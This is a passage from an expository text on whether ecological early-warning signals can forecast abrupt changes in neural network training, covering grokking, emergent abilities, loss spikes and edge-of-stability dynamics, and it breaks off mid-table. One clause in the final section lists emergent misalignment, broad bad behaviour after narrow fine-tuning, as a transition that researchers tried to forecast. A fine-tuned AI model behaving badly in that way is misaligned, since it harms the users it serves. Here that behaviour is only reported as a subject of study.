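Slower recovery from disturbances may not warn engineers who train AI models of an abrupt change, because the warning relies on assumptions that hold well for yeast in a flask but may not hold for a neural network.

### How training works

A neural network turns an input, such as a piece of text, into a prediction using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The loss measures how wrong its predictions are. For a language model, the loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next. Training lowers the loss by repeating one step:

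new weights = old weights − η × slope of the loss

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Calculating the slope from all the data would take too long, so each step estimates it from a small random batch. Engineers usually follow a schedule that raises the learning rate at the start and lowers it later, and they save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training.

This closely resembles the ball in the hilly landscape, with the weights as its position and the loss as its height. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, reviews about 200 papers and marks which parallels researchers have proved in models, measured in real networks or only conjectured. Most of the parallels for training are proved or measured, including long plateaus and noise-driven escape from a valley. Farid calls the analogy weak where the schedule and data change during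 the run, because many classical theorems assume fixed rules of motion. Farid also lists as an open problem whether variance and autocorrelation rise before sudden changes in training.

### A training run and the five assumptions

The theory of critical slowing down assumes that:

- the system stays close to a stable state;
- the driver changes slowly compared with the system's recovery;
- the disturbances are small and keep the same character;
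- someone has a dense record of a variable that takes part in the slowing;
- the coming change is a bifurcation.

The first assumption often fails because the weights keep moving. Farid trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on all the data at every step to eliminate batch noise. Of the 144 runs that trained successfully, none settled at a fixed point. A plateau in the loss may be an unstable state that the weights are slowly leaving, even though it can look stable.

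Two weights are enough to show this. Suppose their product should equal 1, the loss is half the squared error, and both start at the same small value a. With very small steps, they follow

da/dt = a − a³

This is the normal form of the pitchfork with μ fixed at 1, so a = 0 is unstable from the start. If a starts at 0.001, the loss stays within 2% of its initial value of 0.5 for 4.6 units of time, then falls to 0.020 by time 7.6. The drop is abrupt, but no driver has changed and no bifurcation has occurred. Starting ten times closer to zero would lengthen the plateau by only 2.3 units.

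To check the second assumption, researchers must first decide what the driver is. The learning rate, the batch size and the mix of data are good candidates because engineers set them from outside. The curvature of the loss also affects stability, but it depends on the weights, which are the state. By Scheffer and Carpenter's rule, it can count as a driver only if it changes much more slowly than the state. Researchers can therefore treat the slow drift of the weights along a valley as the driver and their quick fluctuations across it as the state, if the drift is slow enough relative to the fluctuations.

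The theory assumes that a system has settled near an equilibrium, but a network's weights often have not settled during training. With learning rate η, each step multiplies a small displacement in a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ, so the recovery rate k is about ηλ per step. At a learning rate of 0.001, recovery takes about 10 steps where the curvature is 100, but 100,000 steps where it is 0.01. In a run of 100,000 steps, the weights would not settle in the flatter direction.

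The learning-rate schedule can also cause a false alarm. Halving the learning rate halves k in every direction, even if the landscape stays the same. If ηλ starts at 0.2 and the random error in the slope does not change, lag-1 autocorrelation rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and the variance falls by about half. Wagner and Eisenman's model of Arctic sea ice showed the same combination without a bifurcation. Since schedules usually lower the learning rate late in the run, autocorrelation may well rise then even if no transition is coming.

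Batch noise also changes during training, because its strength depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the current weights. It is stronger in some directions than in others. Some researchers argue that rare, very large errors matter most, in which case a single batch could carry the weights out of a valley. Farid notes that nobody has measured which law of escape applies when language models train on large collections of text.

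Training loss is recorded at every step, but it is an average over tokens and can hide a change in a single skill. If a new skill affects one token in a thousand and lowers the loss on those tokens by 4, the average falls by only 0.004. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, therefore warns that a smooth loss curve does not rule out an abrupt change. A measure aimed at one skill can reveal such a change. For example, the difference between the loss on the 500th and the 50th token of a text indicates how much a model benefits from earlier text. In one set of experiments, this difference changed abruptly while the overall loss showed only a small bump. But researchers often compute such measures only at checkpoints, which may be too few to estimate autocorrelation, and they have to know beforehand which skill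 to follow.

The last assumption holds for some changes in training. A step that is too large in a steep direction can overshoot the minimum and make the loss unstable, which is a true bifurcation. For sudden gains in ability, the only evidence of a bifurcation is usually the jump. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which gradual improvements in many parts of a network together produced a sharp change.

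### Models of different sizes are separate systems

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Each point on a graph of ability against model size is a different network with its own training run, so the graph does not show one system changing, though it can look like a critical transition with size as the driver. Disturbing a model with 160 million weights has no effect on one with 410 million, so there is no recovery to time and no k. The correlation between results at neighbouring sizes depends largely on which sizes the developers chose to train.

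Dai and colleagues also studied separate systems, keeping each yeast culture at a fixed dilution factor. But each culture was a population that fluctuated and recovered, whereas the weights of a finished model no longer change. Researchers could measure recovery during training at each model size, but they would still need a reason to expect recovery to slow near the size at which an ability appears.

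The spread between runs is a different quantity, which developers can measure by training several models of the same size from different random seeds. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that had not. As model size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped. A developer who trains one model at each size can therefore see a jump at a size that depends partly on chance. Using the same seed at every size does not remove this effect, because the initial weights it produces at different sizes are not meaningfully related.

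Zhao and colleagues also tested larger language models by resetting their last layers 80 times and retraining them on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mix, only some of the models with 0.5 billion weights learned to answer in the required format. All 80 did when the share exceeded 20%. Models with 1.5 billion weights learned the format consistently at 10%.

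If a share q of runs succeeds, the variance between runs includes the term q(1 − q)D², where D is the distance between the successful and unsuccessful groups. The same term appears in a flickering lake. It grows until half the runs succeed, so it could rise before success becomes common, but this rise would come from a changing chance of success, not from slowing recovery. Looking for rare successes may be more useful. If 5% of runs succeed at some size, ten runs have a 40% chance of including at least one success, and fifty have a 92% chance.

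Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found that chance also affects when an ability appears during training. They studied language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds each. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all the models with 160 million or 410 million weights did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the right answer usually stayed very low and then jumped from one checkpoint to the next. (Most checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so a change lasting several hundred steps would also look like a jump.)

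The jump coincided with changes in attention, which determines which earlier tokens the model uses for a prediction. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns into the checkpoint before the jump, they recovered most of the ability. In an artificial task, giving the network the right pattern from the start almost entirely removed the plateau. These results fit a long search for a rare pattern at least as well as a gradual loss of stability.

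### Whether the measure creates the jump

A jump can also come from the way researchers score the answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, began this dispute with a simple calculation. Suppose an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is then p^L. For ten tokens:

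| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the share of correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test makes the rise look even more abrupt. On 100 questions, the model in the first row has about a 91% chance of getting none right, which would make it appear to lack the ability.

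Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing measures. When they scored GPT-3 models on arithmetic by counting wrong digits, performance improved smoothly with model size instead of jumping, and a larger test showed that even the smallest model did better than chance. They also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks through their choice of measure.

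If the jump comes only from how the task is scored, there is no bifurcation for early-warning signals to detect, and developers would do better to extrapolate per-token accuracy. The jump can still matter in practice when a task requires every token to be right, as when one wrong digit in an account number sends a bank transfer to the wrong account.

Scoring does not explain every case. Zhao and colleagues replaced all-or-nothing scores with continuous measures of loss and still found two groups of runs. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures jumped together during training. That result concerns training time, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues wrote about model size. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure explains some but not all reported jumps, and that it is still unclear which jumps reflect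 a real change inside the model.

### Grokking as escape or phase transition

Grokking is a sudden improvement on unseen examples long after a network has learned its training examples. Researchers usually study it in modular arithmetic, where sums wrap around as they do on a clock with p hours. The network soon gets every training sum right but does little better than chance on new ones. After many more training steps, its accuracy on new sums rises sharply. Several accounts from 2026 treat grokking as a transition but differ on what kind.

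*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) compares the network to a ball stuck in the shallower of two valleys until batch noise carries it out. Ersoy and Wiesner used linear networks with only 170 weights and a penalty on large weights, which creates the valleys. From a random start, a network found the best solution in about 10 epochs (passes through the data). When they started it in a poorer valley, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs before abruptly escaping.

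The logarithm of the waiting time rose linearly with batch size divided by learning rate, as in the formula for noise-induced tipping. If the hill makes the wait 100 times longer at one batch size, it makes the wait 10,000 times longer at double that batch size and the same learning rate. While the network is trapped, its settings and the valley stay the same, so k should not fall. This account therefore predicts little or no slowing before the jump, much as noise can tip the pasture well before its fold.

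The experiments show that trapping can cause a long delay, but not that it causes ordinary grokking, which starts from random weights. Linear networks also cannot memorise this kind of training data. The hill that Ersoy and Wiesner inferred from the waiting times was about 50 times higher than the one they calculated from the loss, a difference they attribute to the many directions in which the weights can move. Measuring the hill alone would therefore have given a very poor forecast of the waiting times.

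*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence against batch noise as a general explanation. Its networks trained on all the data at every step, which removes batch noise, and still grokked. The norm, a measure of the overall size of the weights, affected how quickly they grokked but did not have to cross a fixed threshold. In ordinary runs, grokking happened when the norm had fallen to a particular value, but networks also grokked when the norm was held at other values throughout training. Holding it 10% higher roughly doubled the delay. Layer normalisation, a common rescaling step, altered the effect, so these findings may hold only for networks without it.

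Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied a test from physics in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*. A true phase transition becomes sharper as the system grows, while a smooth change stays rounded. They measured size by p, the number of hours on the clock, and kept the network the same. They rejected the network's width, depth and number of weights as measures of size because changing those also changes the kind of system. This is another problem for treating a scaling series as one system.

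Bi and colleagues used the share of all possible sums included in training as the driver. For each combination of size p and share, they trained networks from 50 seeds and measured how strongly each network's internal activity was concentrated in a few patterns. The change became sharper as p grew, and the curves for different sizes crossed at a share of about 0.4. The spread between seeds also kept growing with p, which fitted a phase transition much better than a simple model in which the spread levels off. But Bi and colleagues could not tell whether the transition was continuous or a jump between two coexisting states.

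Even if they are right, this is a transition in the final result as the amount of data changes, which does not imply that recovery slows before the jump within a single run. Training also stopped after 40,000 steps, so some networks classed as failures might have grokked later, and part of the boundary could be due to the time limit.

Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, proposes another mechanism, self-organised criticality, in which a system moves to a critical point by itself. If so, there would be no outside driver to track. Researchers have proposed indicators for grokking, but they do not agree on the mechanism, so a signal that works in one task may fail in another.

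### Experiments no lake allows

Training has one great advantage over lakes and ocean currents: researchers can record every weight, return to an earlier state and run the same stretch again. They could measure recovery directly as follows:

1. Load the same checkpoint twice.
2. Change the weights of one copy slightly.
3. Train both copies on the same batches in the same order.
4. Measure how quickly the difference between them shrinks.

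Both copies of the model receive the same batches, so much of the noise cancels out. Two lakes can't be matched this closely in their initial state and weather. Repeating the test at later checkpoints would show whether the recovery rate k is falling. The main difficulty is that the loss is almost flat in many directions throughout training, so slow recovery in some of them is normal. Researchers would have to look for a direction in which recovery becomes slower from one checkpoint to the next.

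Truong and colleagues applied a simple push of this kind by rescaling the weights once, after the network had memorised its examples, and then continuing training. The weight norm returned towards its usual course, and grokking occurred within about 15% of the normal time.

Researchers can also continue training from one checkpoint several times, using different batches each time. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which copies that separated early could end in different valleys, while copies that separated later tended to reach closely connected solutions. The same method could help settle the dispute over grokking. Copies made during the plateau should jump at widely different times if noise triggers the jump, and at about the same time if the weights are following a nearly fixed path.

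Such tests need not take much compute. Ten copies of 1,000 steps each add about 7% to the compute for a run of 143,000 steps. But estimating a false-alarm rate takes many complete runs, including some without a jump, and few developers can afford those for their largest models. Most would have to use smaller models, and Barez and colleagues caution that no study has shown that numerical results from grokking carry over to large-scale language model training.

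## Loss spikes and the edge of stability in training

When the learning rate is too high for the curvature of the loss, each training step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, and the loss rises instead of falling. Engineers can calculate the threshold for this bifurcation from these two values.

### The stability threshold

Take a valley in which the loss is S·x²/2, where x is the distance from the valley floor and S is the curvature. The slope at x is S·x, so one step with learning rate η gives

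new x = (1 − ηS)·x

The distance shrinks as long as ηS is between 0 and 2. With η = 0.01, the limit is S = 200. A network's loss has a different curvature in each direction, and the most strongly curved direction becomes unstable first. Researchers therefore track the largest curvature at the current weights, which they call the sharpness.

Random batches add noise. If the noise has a fixed strength, the variance of x is proportional to 1/(1 − (1 − ηS)²), and its lag-1 autocorrelation is 1 − ηS. For η = 0.01:

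| Sharpness S | Variance relative to S = 100 | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 190 | 5 | −0.90 |
| 199 | 50 | −0.99 |
| 201 | grows without limit | none |

Recovery slows near the threshold, as it does in the pasture. A displacement takes about 7 steps to halve at S = 190 and 69 steps at S = 199. But the lag-1 autocorrelation falls towards −1, because the weights land on opposite sides of the valley at successive steps. The same fall occurs in a population that breeds once a year, before good and bad years start to alternate. The lag-2 autocorrelation, which compares weights two steps apart, rises instead. It equals (1 − ηS)², which goes from 0 at S = 100 to 0.98 at S = 199.

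Engineers usually record the loss rather than x, and the loss's autocorrelation depends on the shape of the valley. In a perfectly symmetrical valley, both sides have the same loss, so the loss does not alternate and its lag-1 autocorrelation rises towards 1. In a lopsided valley, the loss alternates along with x. In the small transformer that Farid trained without batch noise, after subtraction of its slow trend, the loss had a lag-1 autocorrelation of about −0.99 at the smallest learning rates.

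### Why training stays near the threshold

In 2021, Cohen and colleagues showed that training often brings a network to this threshold by itself. When they trained on all the data at every step, the sharpness rose to about 2/η, a process they called progressive sharpening. It then hovered there while the loss kept falling unevenly. They called this regime the edge of stability and, according to *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026), found it across many architectures, data sets and loss functions.

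Damian and colleagues explained why the weights do not fly out of the valley. Wide swings across the valley also push the weights towards places where it is flatter. Their simplified model has two rules:

new q = (1 − ηS)·q

new S = S + η(α − βq²)

Here q is the displacement in the sharpest direction, α is the strength of progressive sharpening, and β measures how strongly the swings reduce the sharpness S. While q is small, S rises. Once S passes 2/η, the swings grow until βq² exceeds α. S then falls below 2/η, the swings die down, and the cycle starts again.

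Suppose the learning rate η is 0.01 and the sharpness S rises by 0.1 per step when the swings are negligible. Suppose q is 1% of the size at which the two effects balance when S reaches 200. The sharpness then climbs to about 209 before dropping to about 189, and the swings peak at nearly four times the balancing size. The loss rises temporarily, but training does not diverge.

Later models describe this cycle in more detail. *Edge Flow* (2026), for example, presents a continuous-time model that reproduces the loss spikes and the oscillating sharpness. The origin of α is less clear. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) points out that earlier work assumed progressive sharpening without defining its mechanism.

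According to *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), noise from random batches adds to the swings, which lower the sharpness further, so the sharpness settles below 2/η. The batch sharpness, which is the average curvature of a batch's loss along that batch's own slope, settles at 2/η instead. An engineer who compared only the ordinary sharpness with 2/η might therefore see a safety margin that does not exist.

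The sharpness can also stay above the limit without causing divergence. In November 2026, Farid reported measurements from 26 runs of the small transformer. At every step measured, between two and six curvatures exceeded 2/η, and the largest was 5% to 14% above it. But the curvature along the steps taken averaged 2/η to within 0.2%. The sharpest directions kept changing places, so the swings did not simply build up along one of them.

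These results limit the use of early-warning signals for predicting loss spikes and divergence. The sharpness approaches the threshold early in training and then stays near it, so slow recovery becomes normal and can't be used to tell whether a spike is coming. Autocorrelation is no better at predicting divergence. In Farid's runs it rose from about −0.99 at the smallest learning rates to between −0.66 and −0.32 at the largest ones that still trained. In two of the three sets of runs, training diverged at some learning rates but succeeded at slightly larger ones, so there was no single threshold to predict.

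### A spike in two weights

The loss can jump further where the valley is much too sharp for the learning rate. The network with two weights whose product should equal 1 has a valley of perfect solutions, and the curvature across it is the sum of the squared weights. Farid started the weights near 1.6 and 0.4, where the curvature was 2.74, and used a learning rate of 0.95, which is stable only for curvatures below 2.11. The loss jumped from 0.064 to 0.66 within two steps. The overshooting also moved the weights along the valley, and they settled where the curvature was 2.01.

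Researchers call this kind of spike a catapult. It can leave the network in a flatter region of the loss landscape, so a spike is not always harmful. Whether spikes in large runs are catapults, other crossings of the stability threshold, or escapes from one basin to another is an open problem, according to Farid.

### When Adam reacts too slowly

Most large language models are trained with Adam or a close variant, which adjusts the step size for each weight. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average v of the squared slope g² and divides the step by √v:

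new v = β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²

Adam divides the learning rate η by √v, where v is a running average of squared slopes, and the setting β₂ determines how long past slopes affect v. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* that this average can cause a spike even if the curvature never changes. On the loss x²/2, whose curvature is 1, plain gradient descent is stable at any learning rate below 2. Adam also averages the slope itself, which raises the limit to 38 at the usual setting, but the limit then applies to η/√v instead of η. As the weights approach the minimum, the slopes shrink, v decays and η/√v rises, so it can exceed 38 even when η is tiny.

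Crossing the limit makes the slopes grow, but v continues to fall until the current g² exceeds it. With β₂ = 0.999, each later step closes only 0.1% of the gap between v and g². In a run with β₂ = 0.99, instability began at step 782, but v did not start to rise until step 845, and the loss spiked in between. In another run, with β₂ = 0.5 and less averaging of the slope, v reacted at once and the loss only oscillated. Like the nutrients in a lake, v can change slowly while the weights fluctuate quickly. But v also responds to the instability and eventually ends it, which an outside driver would not do.

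To predict a spike, Bai and colleagues use the curvature C in the direction of the slope. For plain gradient descent, the change in loss over one step is roughly

−η·|g|²·(1 − ηC/2)

The loss therefore rises if C exceeds 2/η. For Adam, they rescale the curvatures to account for its changing step sizes. The sharpness is the largest curvature in any direction, so it can exceed the limit while C is below it. In one small network, the rescaled sharpness crossed the limit at epoch 179, and the loss spiked at epoch 184, when C also crossed the limit. In another, the sharpness exceeded the limit at ten points, but only seven spikes occurred, all when C was also above the limit.

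The sharpness gave a few epochs' warning but also produced false alarms. C was more accurate because computing it is close to calculating whether the next step will raise the loss, which is also why it gives almost no lead time.

Larger models were harder to test. A transformer with about 10 million weights had seven spikes, but random batches made C too erratic to use directly. Bai and colleagues therefore required C to exceed the limit at the previous, current and following steps. This test matched all seven spikes, but during a run it can't be applied to a step until the next one is complete. In a 187-million-weight language model, they examined one spike and found that C exceeded the limit at its onset. They describe the calculation as demanding for models much larger than 200 million weights.

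The evidence for the mechanism is stronger than the evidence for forecasting, because lowering β₂ made spikes less frequent in both transformers. Lowering β₂ probably doesn't prevent all spikes, since the K2-Horizon language models, which have up to 375 billion weights, used β₂ = 0.95 and still had hundreds of them.

### Rounding errors that build up for most of a run

Some runs look normal for most of training before the loss rises irreversibly. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) call these failures time-bomb spikes and trace them to the output layer, where a language model scores each possible next token.

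Only the differences between scores affect the model's predictions. Adam can slowly push all the scores in the same direction, which would be harmless in exact arithmetic. But training often uses BF16, a 16-bit format whose rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers. Neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.008 apart between 1 and 2, but 1 apart between 128 and 256. Scores of 200.1 and 200.4 therefore both round to 200, which erases a difference that should make one token 35% more likely than the other.

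To measure this error, Chen and colleagues recalculated the scores in a more precise 32-bit format and compared the results. They trained models with 28 million weights on 16 billion tokens, about 28 times the compute-optimal number. The rounding error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. Models that used BF16 for both storing the output layer and calculating with it failed first, those that used BF16 only for the calculations failed later, and those with a 32-bit output layer remained stable in all five repetitions.

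Changing the precision changed the outcome, which is better evidence of a cause than a rising trend alone. It also shows that the measurement to watch is the rounding error, not the size of the scores. The scores grew in the 32-bit models too, without any failure, so large scores by themselves would have given a false alarm. Chen and colleagues do not say how many steps of warning the rounding error gives, and they used unusually high learning rates to provoke the failures. They saw similar late failures in models with 404 million weights, but the findings may not carry over to larger models trained at normal rates.

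Engineers can prevent these failures without 32-bit arithmetic by penalising large scores, subtracting the average drift after each step, or replacing Adam with a simpler optimiser in the output layer. All three kept the rounding error bounded in the 28-million-weight models.

### Hundreds of spikes in six large models

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, gives an unusually full record of spikes in large runs. The team counted a spike when the loss rose above its recent median by more than five times its typical fluctuation. They often restarted from a checkpoint, so the table separates spikes on the path to the final model from those in stretches of training they later discarded.

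| Weights | Training steps | Spikes on final path | Spikes in discarded stretches | Rollbacks of more than 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 |
| 3.7 billion | 1.1 million | 225 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 billion | 1.1 million | 403 | 106 | 43 |
| 32 billion | 1.1 million | 100 | 5 | 13 |
| 36 billion | 1.1 million | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| 375 billion | 450,000 | 154 | 222 | 40 |

Model size is a poor predictor of the number of loss spikes. The data cannot be the only cause of the spikes, because the models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights received the same batches in the same order, yet the smaller one had about four times as many spikes on its final path. Most spikes in the largest model were brief. In the first of its two training phases, half of those on the final path lasted four steps or fewer.

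The team also tested whether the gradient norm, the overall size of the slope, gives a warning in the largest model. It helped predict a spike only in the last ten steps beforehand. In the first phase, each standard deviation the norm rose above its usual level in those steps multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9. The norm 11 to 100 steps before a spike added no measurable predictive information. The late rise may already be part of the spike, so the team does not treat it as an independent warning.

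Even taken at face value, the signal is weak. Spikes on the final path of that phase began about once every 2,500 steps. A norm two standard deviations above normal would raise the chance of a spike starting at the next step to about 1 in 700, so after nearly every alarm, no spike would start at the next step.

The overall gradient norm, which combines all layers, may also hide the relevant change. Before the spike that Bai and colleagues examined in their model with 187 million weights, the gradients in certain layers became unusually small. An engineer watching only for a rise would miss this drop.

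### Rolling back and slowing down

Because the warning time is so short, engineers mostly respond after a spike has begun. For the largest K2-Horizon model, a program checked the recent losses every 30 minutes. If the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten consecutive steps and exceeded 1.2 at least once, the program restarted the run from the last checkpoint before the problem. The team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, so a successful restart discarded little work. A similar monitor for an earlier 70-billion-weight model, described in *K2-V2* (2025), ignored narrow spikes because the loss often recovered on its own.

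Restarting does not always work. Near step 199,555, the loss of the 375-billion-weight model jumped from about 0.9 to 18. The team restarted from step 199,500, but five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there or within the next four steps. Rolling back to step 196,000 got the run past that point. Further spikes followed, and the team restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times before rolling back to step 200,000 got the run past the next trouble spot.

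The repeated failures suggest that the conditions for a spike were already present in the checkpoint at step 199,500, nearly 40 steps before the spike began and well before the gradient norm showed any sign of it. A better precursor may therefore exist in the weights or in Adam's running averages, and replaying such a checkpoint would be a good way to look for it.

Another common response to a loss spike is to skip the batches suspected of causing it. This helped Google restart training of its PaLM language model, but Chen and colleagues found that it only postponed the next spike in their own models. When PaLM's developers replayed the same batches from a different checkpoint, the loss did not spike, so whether a batch sets off a spike depends on the state of the model.

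A lower learning rate raises the limit 2/η and makes each overshoot smaller. The K2 records fit this explanation. In the 0.9-billion-weight model, whose learning rate declined during the run, 91% of spikes came in the first 40% of training. In the larger models, the rate stayed at its peak, and only 43% to 67% of spikes came that early. The team calls the learning rate only a likely reason for the difference, since the models differ in other ways too.

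The 2025 paper *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* describes loss spikes from which chemistry models did not recover. It reports that a much lower learning rate prevented the spikes but slowed training and led to a higher final loss. An early warning would therefore be useful to engineers, who could then lower the rate only when necessary.

### Specific and generic precursors

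Each measurement discussed so far relates to a particular mechanism, although curvature covers several ways of overshooting. Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, instead looked for a warning in the loss history alone. They trained transformers to do modular addition and calculated the roughness of the logarithm of the loss over the latest 500 steps, defined as the typical change from one step to the next divided by the overall spread. An alarm went off when roughness fell below a threshold chosen on other runs.

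The alarm went off within the 500 steps before each of the 23 spikes in the test runs. A second rule, based on the complexity of the loss pattern, caught 22 of them. Both rules raised 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 steps. Over the 450,000 steps of the largest K2-Horizon run, that rate would produce about 110 false alarms, fewer than the 154 spikes on its final path.

Lower roughness means higher autocorrelation. In a series without a trend, the square of the roughness equals 2(1 − lag-1 autocorrelation), so a fall from 1.0 to 0.5 corresponds to a rise in autocorrelation from 0.50 to 0.88. This change is in the direction the ecological rule predicts, unlike the change in x in the simple valley. It does not show that recovery had slowed, however, because a steady decline in the loss and weaker batch noise also reduce roughness.

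It is also unclear whether the rule would work for language models. Chen and colleagues cite researchers who traced one kind of spike, common in modular arithmetic, to numerical errors in calculating the slope. Those researchers looked for such spikes in language-model training and found none. If Karlov and Kravatskiy's runs contained mainly this kind of spike, their alarm may apply less widely than its use of the loss alone suggests.

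The two approaches could complement each other. A smoothness alarm takes almost no compute but does not indicate what to change. Growing rounding error suggests changing the precision of the output layer, while high rescaled curvature together with a slowly reacting v suggests changing β₂. Calculating curvature at every step would take too much compute in a large run, but engineers could calculate it only after the alarm goes off, and save a checkpoint at the same time.

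## Warning signals for sudden changes in what a model does

Engineers can see a loss spike in the training log as it happens. A new ability or harmful behavior may barely change the average loss, so researchers have looked for other measurements that change before these appear. Of this work, *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (Hennick and Corlouer, 2026) follows the theory of critical slowing down most closely.

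### Losses that fluctuate together

If the loss landscape flattens in one direction, the recovery rate falls and the weights wander further that way. All the examples whose loss depends on that direction then become easier or harder together. Hennick and Corlouer look for this shared movement as follows:

1. Choose a set of probe examples.
2. At regular intervals during training, record the model's loss on each one.
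3. Over a sliding window of these records, calculate the covariance between every two examples and arrange the results in a square matrix.
4. Calculate the matrix's eigenvalues, which measure how much of the fluctuation belongs to each independent pattern.
5. Take the variance of the eigenvalues, which they call the spectral heat capacity.

Suppose there are four probe examples, and the loss on each has a variance of 1:

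| Correlation between any two examples | Eigenvalues | Spectral heat capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 3.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.43 |

No single example fluctuates more in the last row than in the first, so the change is visible only in the matrix. The calculation also takes little compute, because it only involves running the model on the probe examples.

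Other changes can also raise the heat capacity. If every fluctuation doubles in size while the correlation stays at 0.5, the heat capacity rises from 0.75 to 12. Ordinary gradual learning can raise it too, because losses that fall steadily within the same window vary together.

Hennick and Corlouer tested the indicator on simple linear networks, grokking, emergent misalignment (broad bad behaviour after narrow fine-tuning) and the formation of induction heads, which let a model continue a repeated sequence. The heat capacity spiked before the transition in essentially all tests, without tuning. But they already knew that each setting contained a transition, so their tests have the same selection problem as studies of collapsed lakes. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, points out that Hennick and Corlouer report no lead time, no false-alarm rate and no comparison with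 simpler indicators.

The result also depends on the probe examples. The matrix cannot show a change that does not affect the losses on those examples, just as a fish survey that counts only adults can miss slowing among the juveniles. A small random sample covers the whole task in modular arithmetic, but for a large language model someone has to decide beforehand which skills and behaviours to watch.

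### A signal that came before grokking

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) measures how much the order of two training steps affects a model's weights. Xu trains the model on batch A and then batch B, then goes back to the same starting weights and trains on B and then A. The two orders lead to different weights where the loss landscape curves, but to the same weights if its slope is the same everywhere. Xu divides the distance between the two results by the product of the two step lengths and calls this the commutator defect. The method gives a warning of grokking when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its early value.

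One task was to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Xu trained 13 small transformers at learning rates that differed by up to a factor of 100, and 12 of them grokked. The alarm came before grokking in 11 of those runs and never went off in the twelfth. For the 11 runs, Xu fitted

lead time = 0.149·T^1.18

where T is the training step at which the network grokked. The fit is very close (R² = 0.99), and a second task, predicting how deeply brackets are nested, gave an exponent of 1.13.

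The formula is less useful than the fit suggests. The lead time is T minus the step of the alarm, and every alarm came within the first 3,000 steps, so slow runs automatically have long leads. Using the formula also requires knowing T, which a forecaster is trying to predict. Two runs with the same learning rate both set off the alarm at step 1,500, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. For the slowest run, which grokked at step 115,000, the formula gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, longer than the run itself.

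False alarms are a bigger problem. A companion paper, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026), covers six arithmetic tasks, of which the networks grokked four. The defect eventually grew at least 513-fold on those four tasks and at most 47-fold on the other two. Xu acknowledges that this separation is visible only in retrospect, because the two groups overlap early in training. An alarm set at a hundredfold increase would have told them apart, with less advance warning, but only someone who had already seen both groups could have chosen that threshold.

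The defect's definition may explain some of its growth in networks that never grok. If the slopes on both batches shrink tenfold while the curvature stays the same, the distance between the two results shrinks tenfold but the product of the step lengths shrinks a hundredfold, so their ratio, the defect, grows tenfold. Slopes tend to shrink once a network has memorised its training examples, whether or not it will later grok.

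### Forecasting one ability

Howe set out to test an indicator the way one would test a weather forecast. The forecaster must predict the interval in which an ability will appear. Researchers then measure the lead time, check how often the ability appears within that interval, and count alarms in runs where it never appears.

The ability was induction: if a text has mentioned "Anna Petrov" and "Anna" comes up again, the model predicts "Petrov". To do so, it must find where the current token appeared before and look up what followed. This relies on an attention head in an earlier layer that attends from each token to the one before it. Howe used the strength of this previous-token head as the precursor.

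The first experiment trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings but different random seeds. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Howe compared the precursor with a rule based on training loss, choosing the rule's threshold with hindsight so that it would perform as well as possible.

| Alarm rule | Rank correlation with the time of emergence | Median lead time |
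|---|---|---|
| Previous-token score reaches 0.10 | 0.977 | 975 steps |
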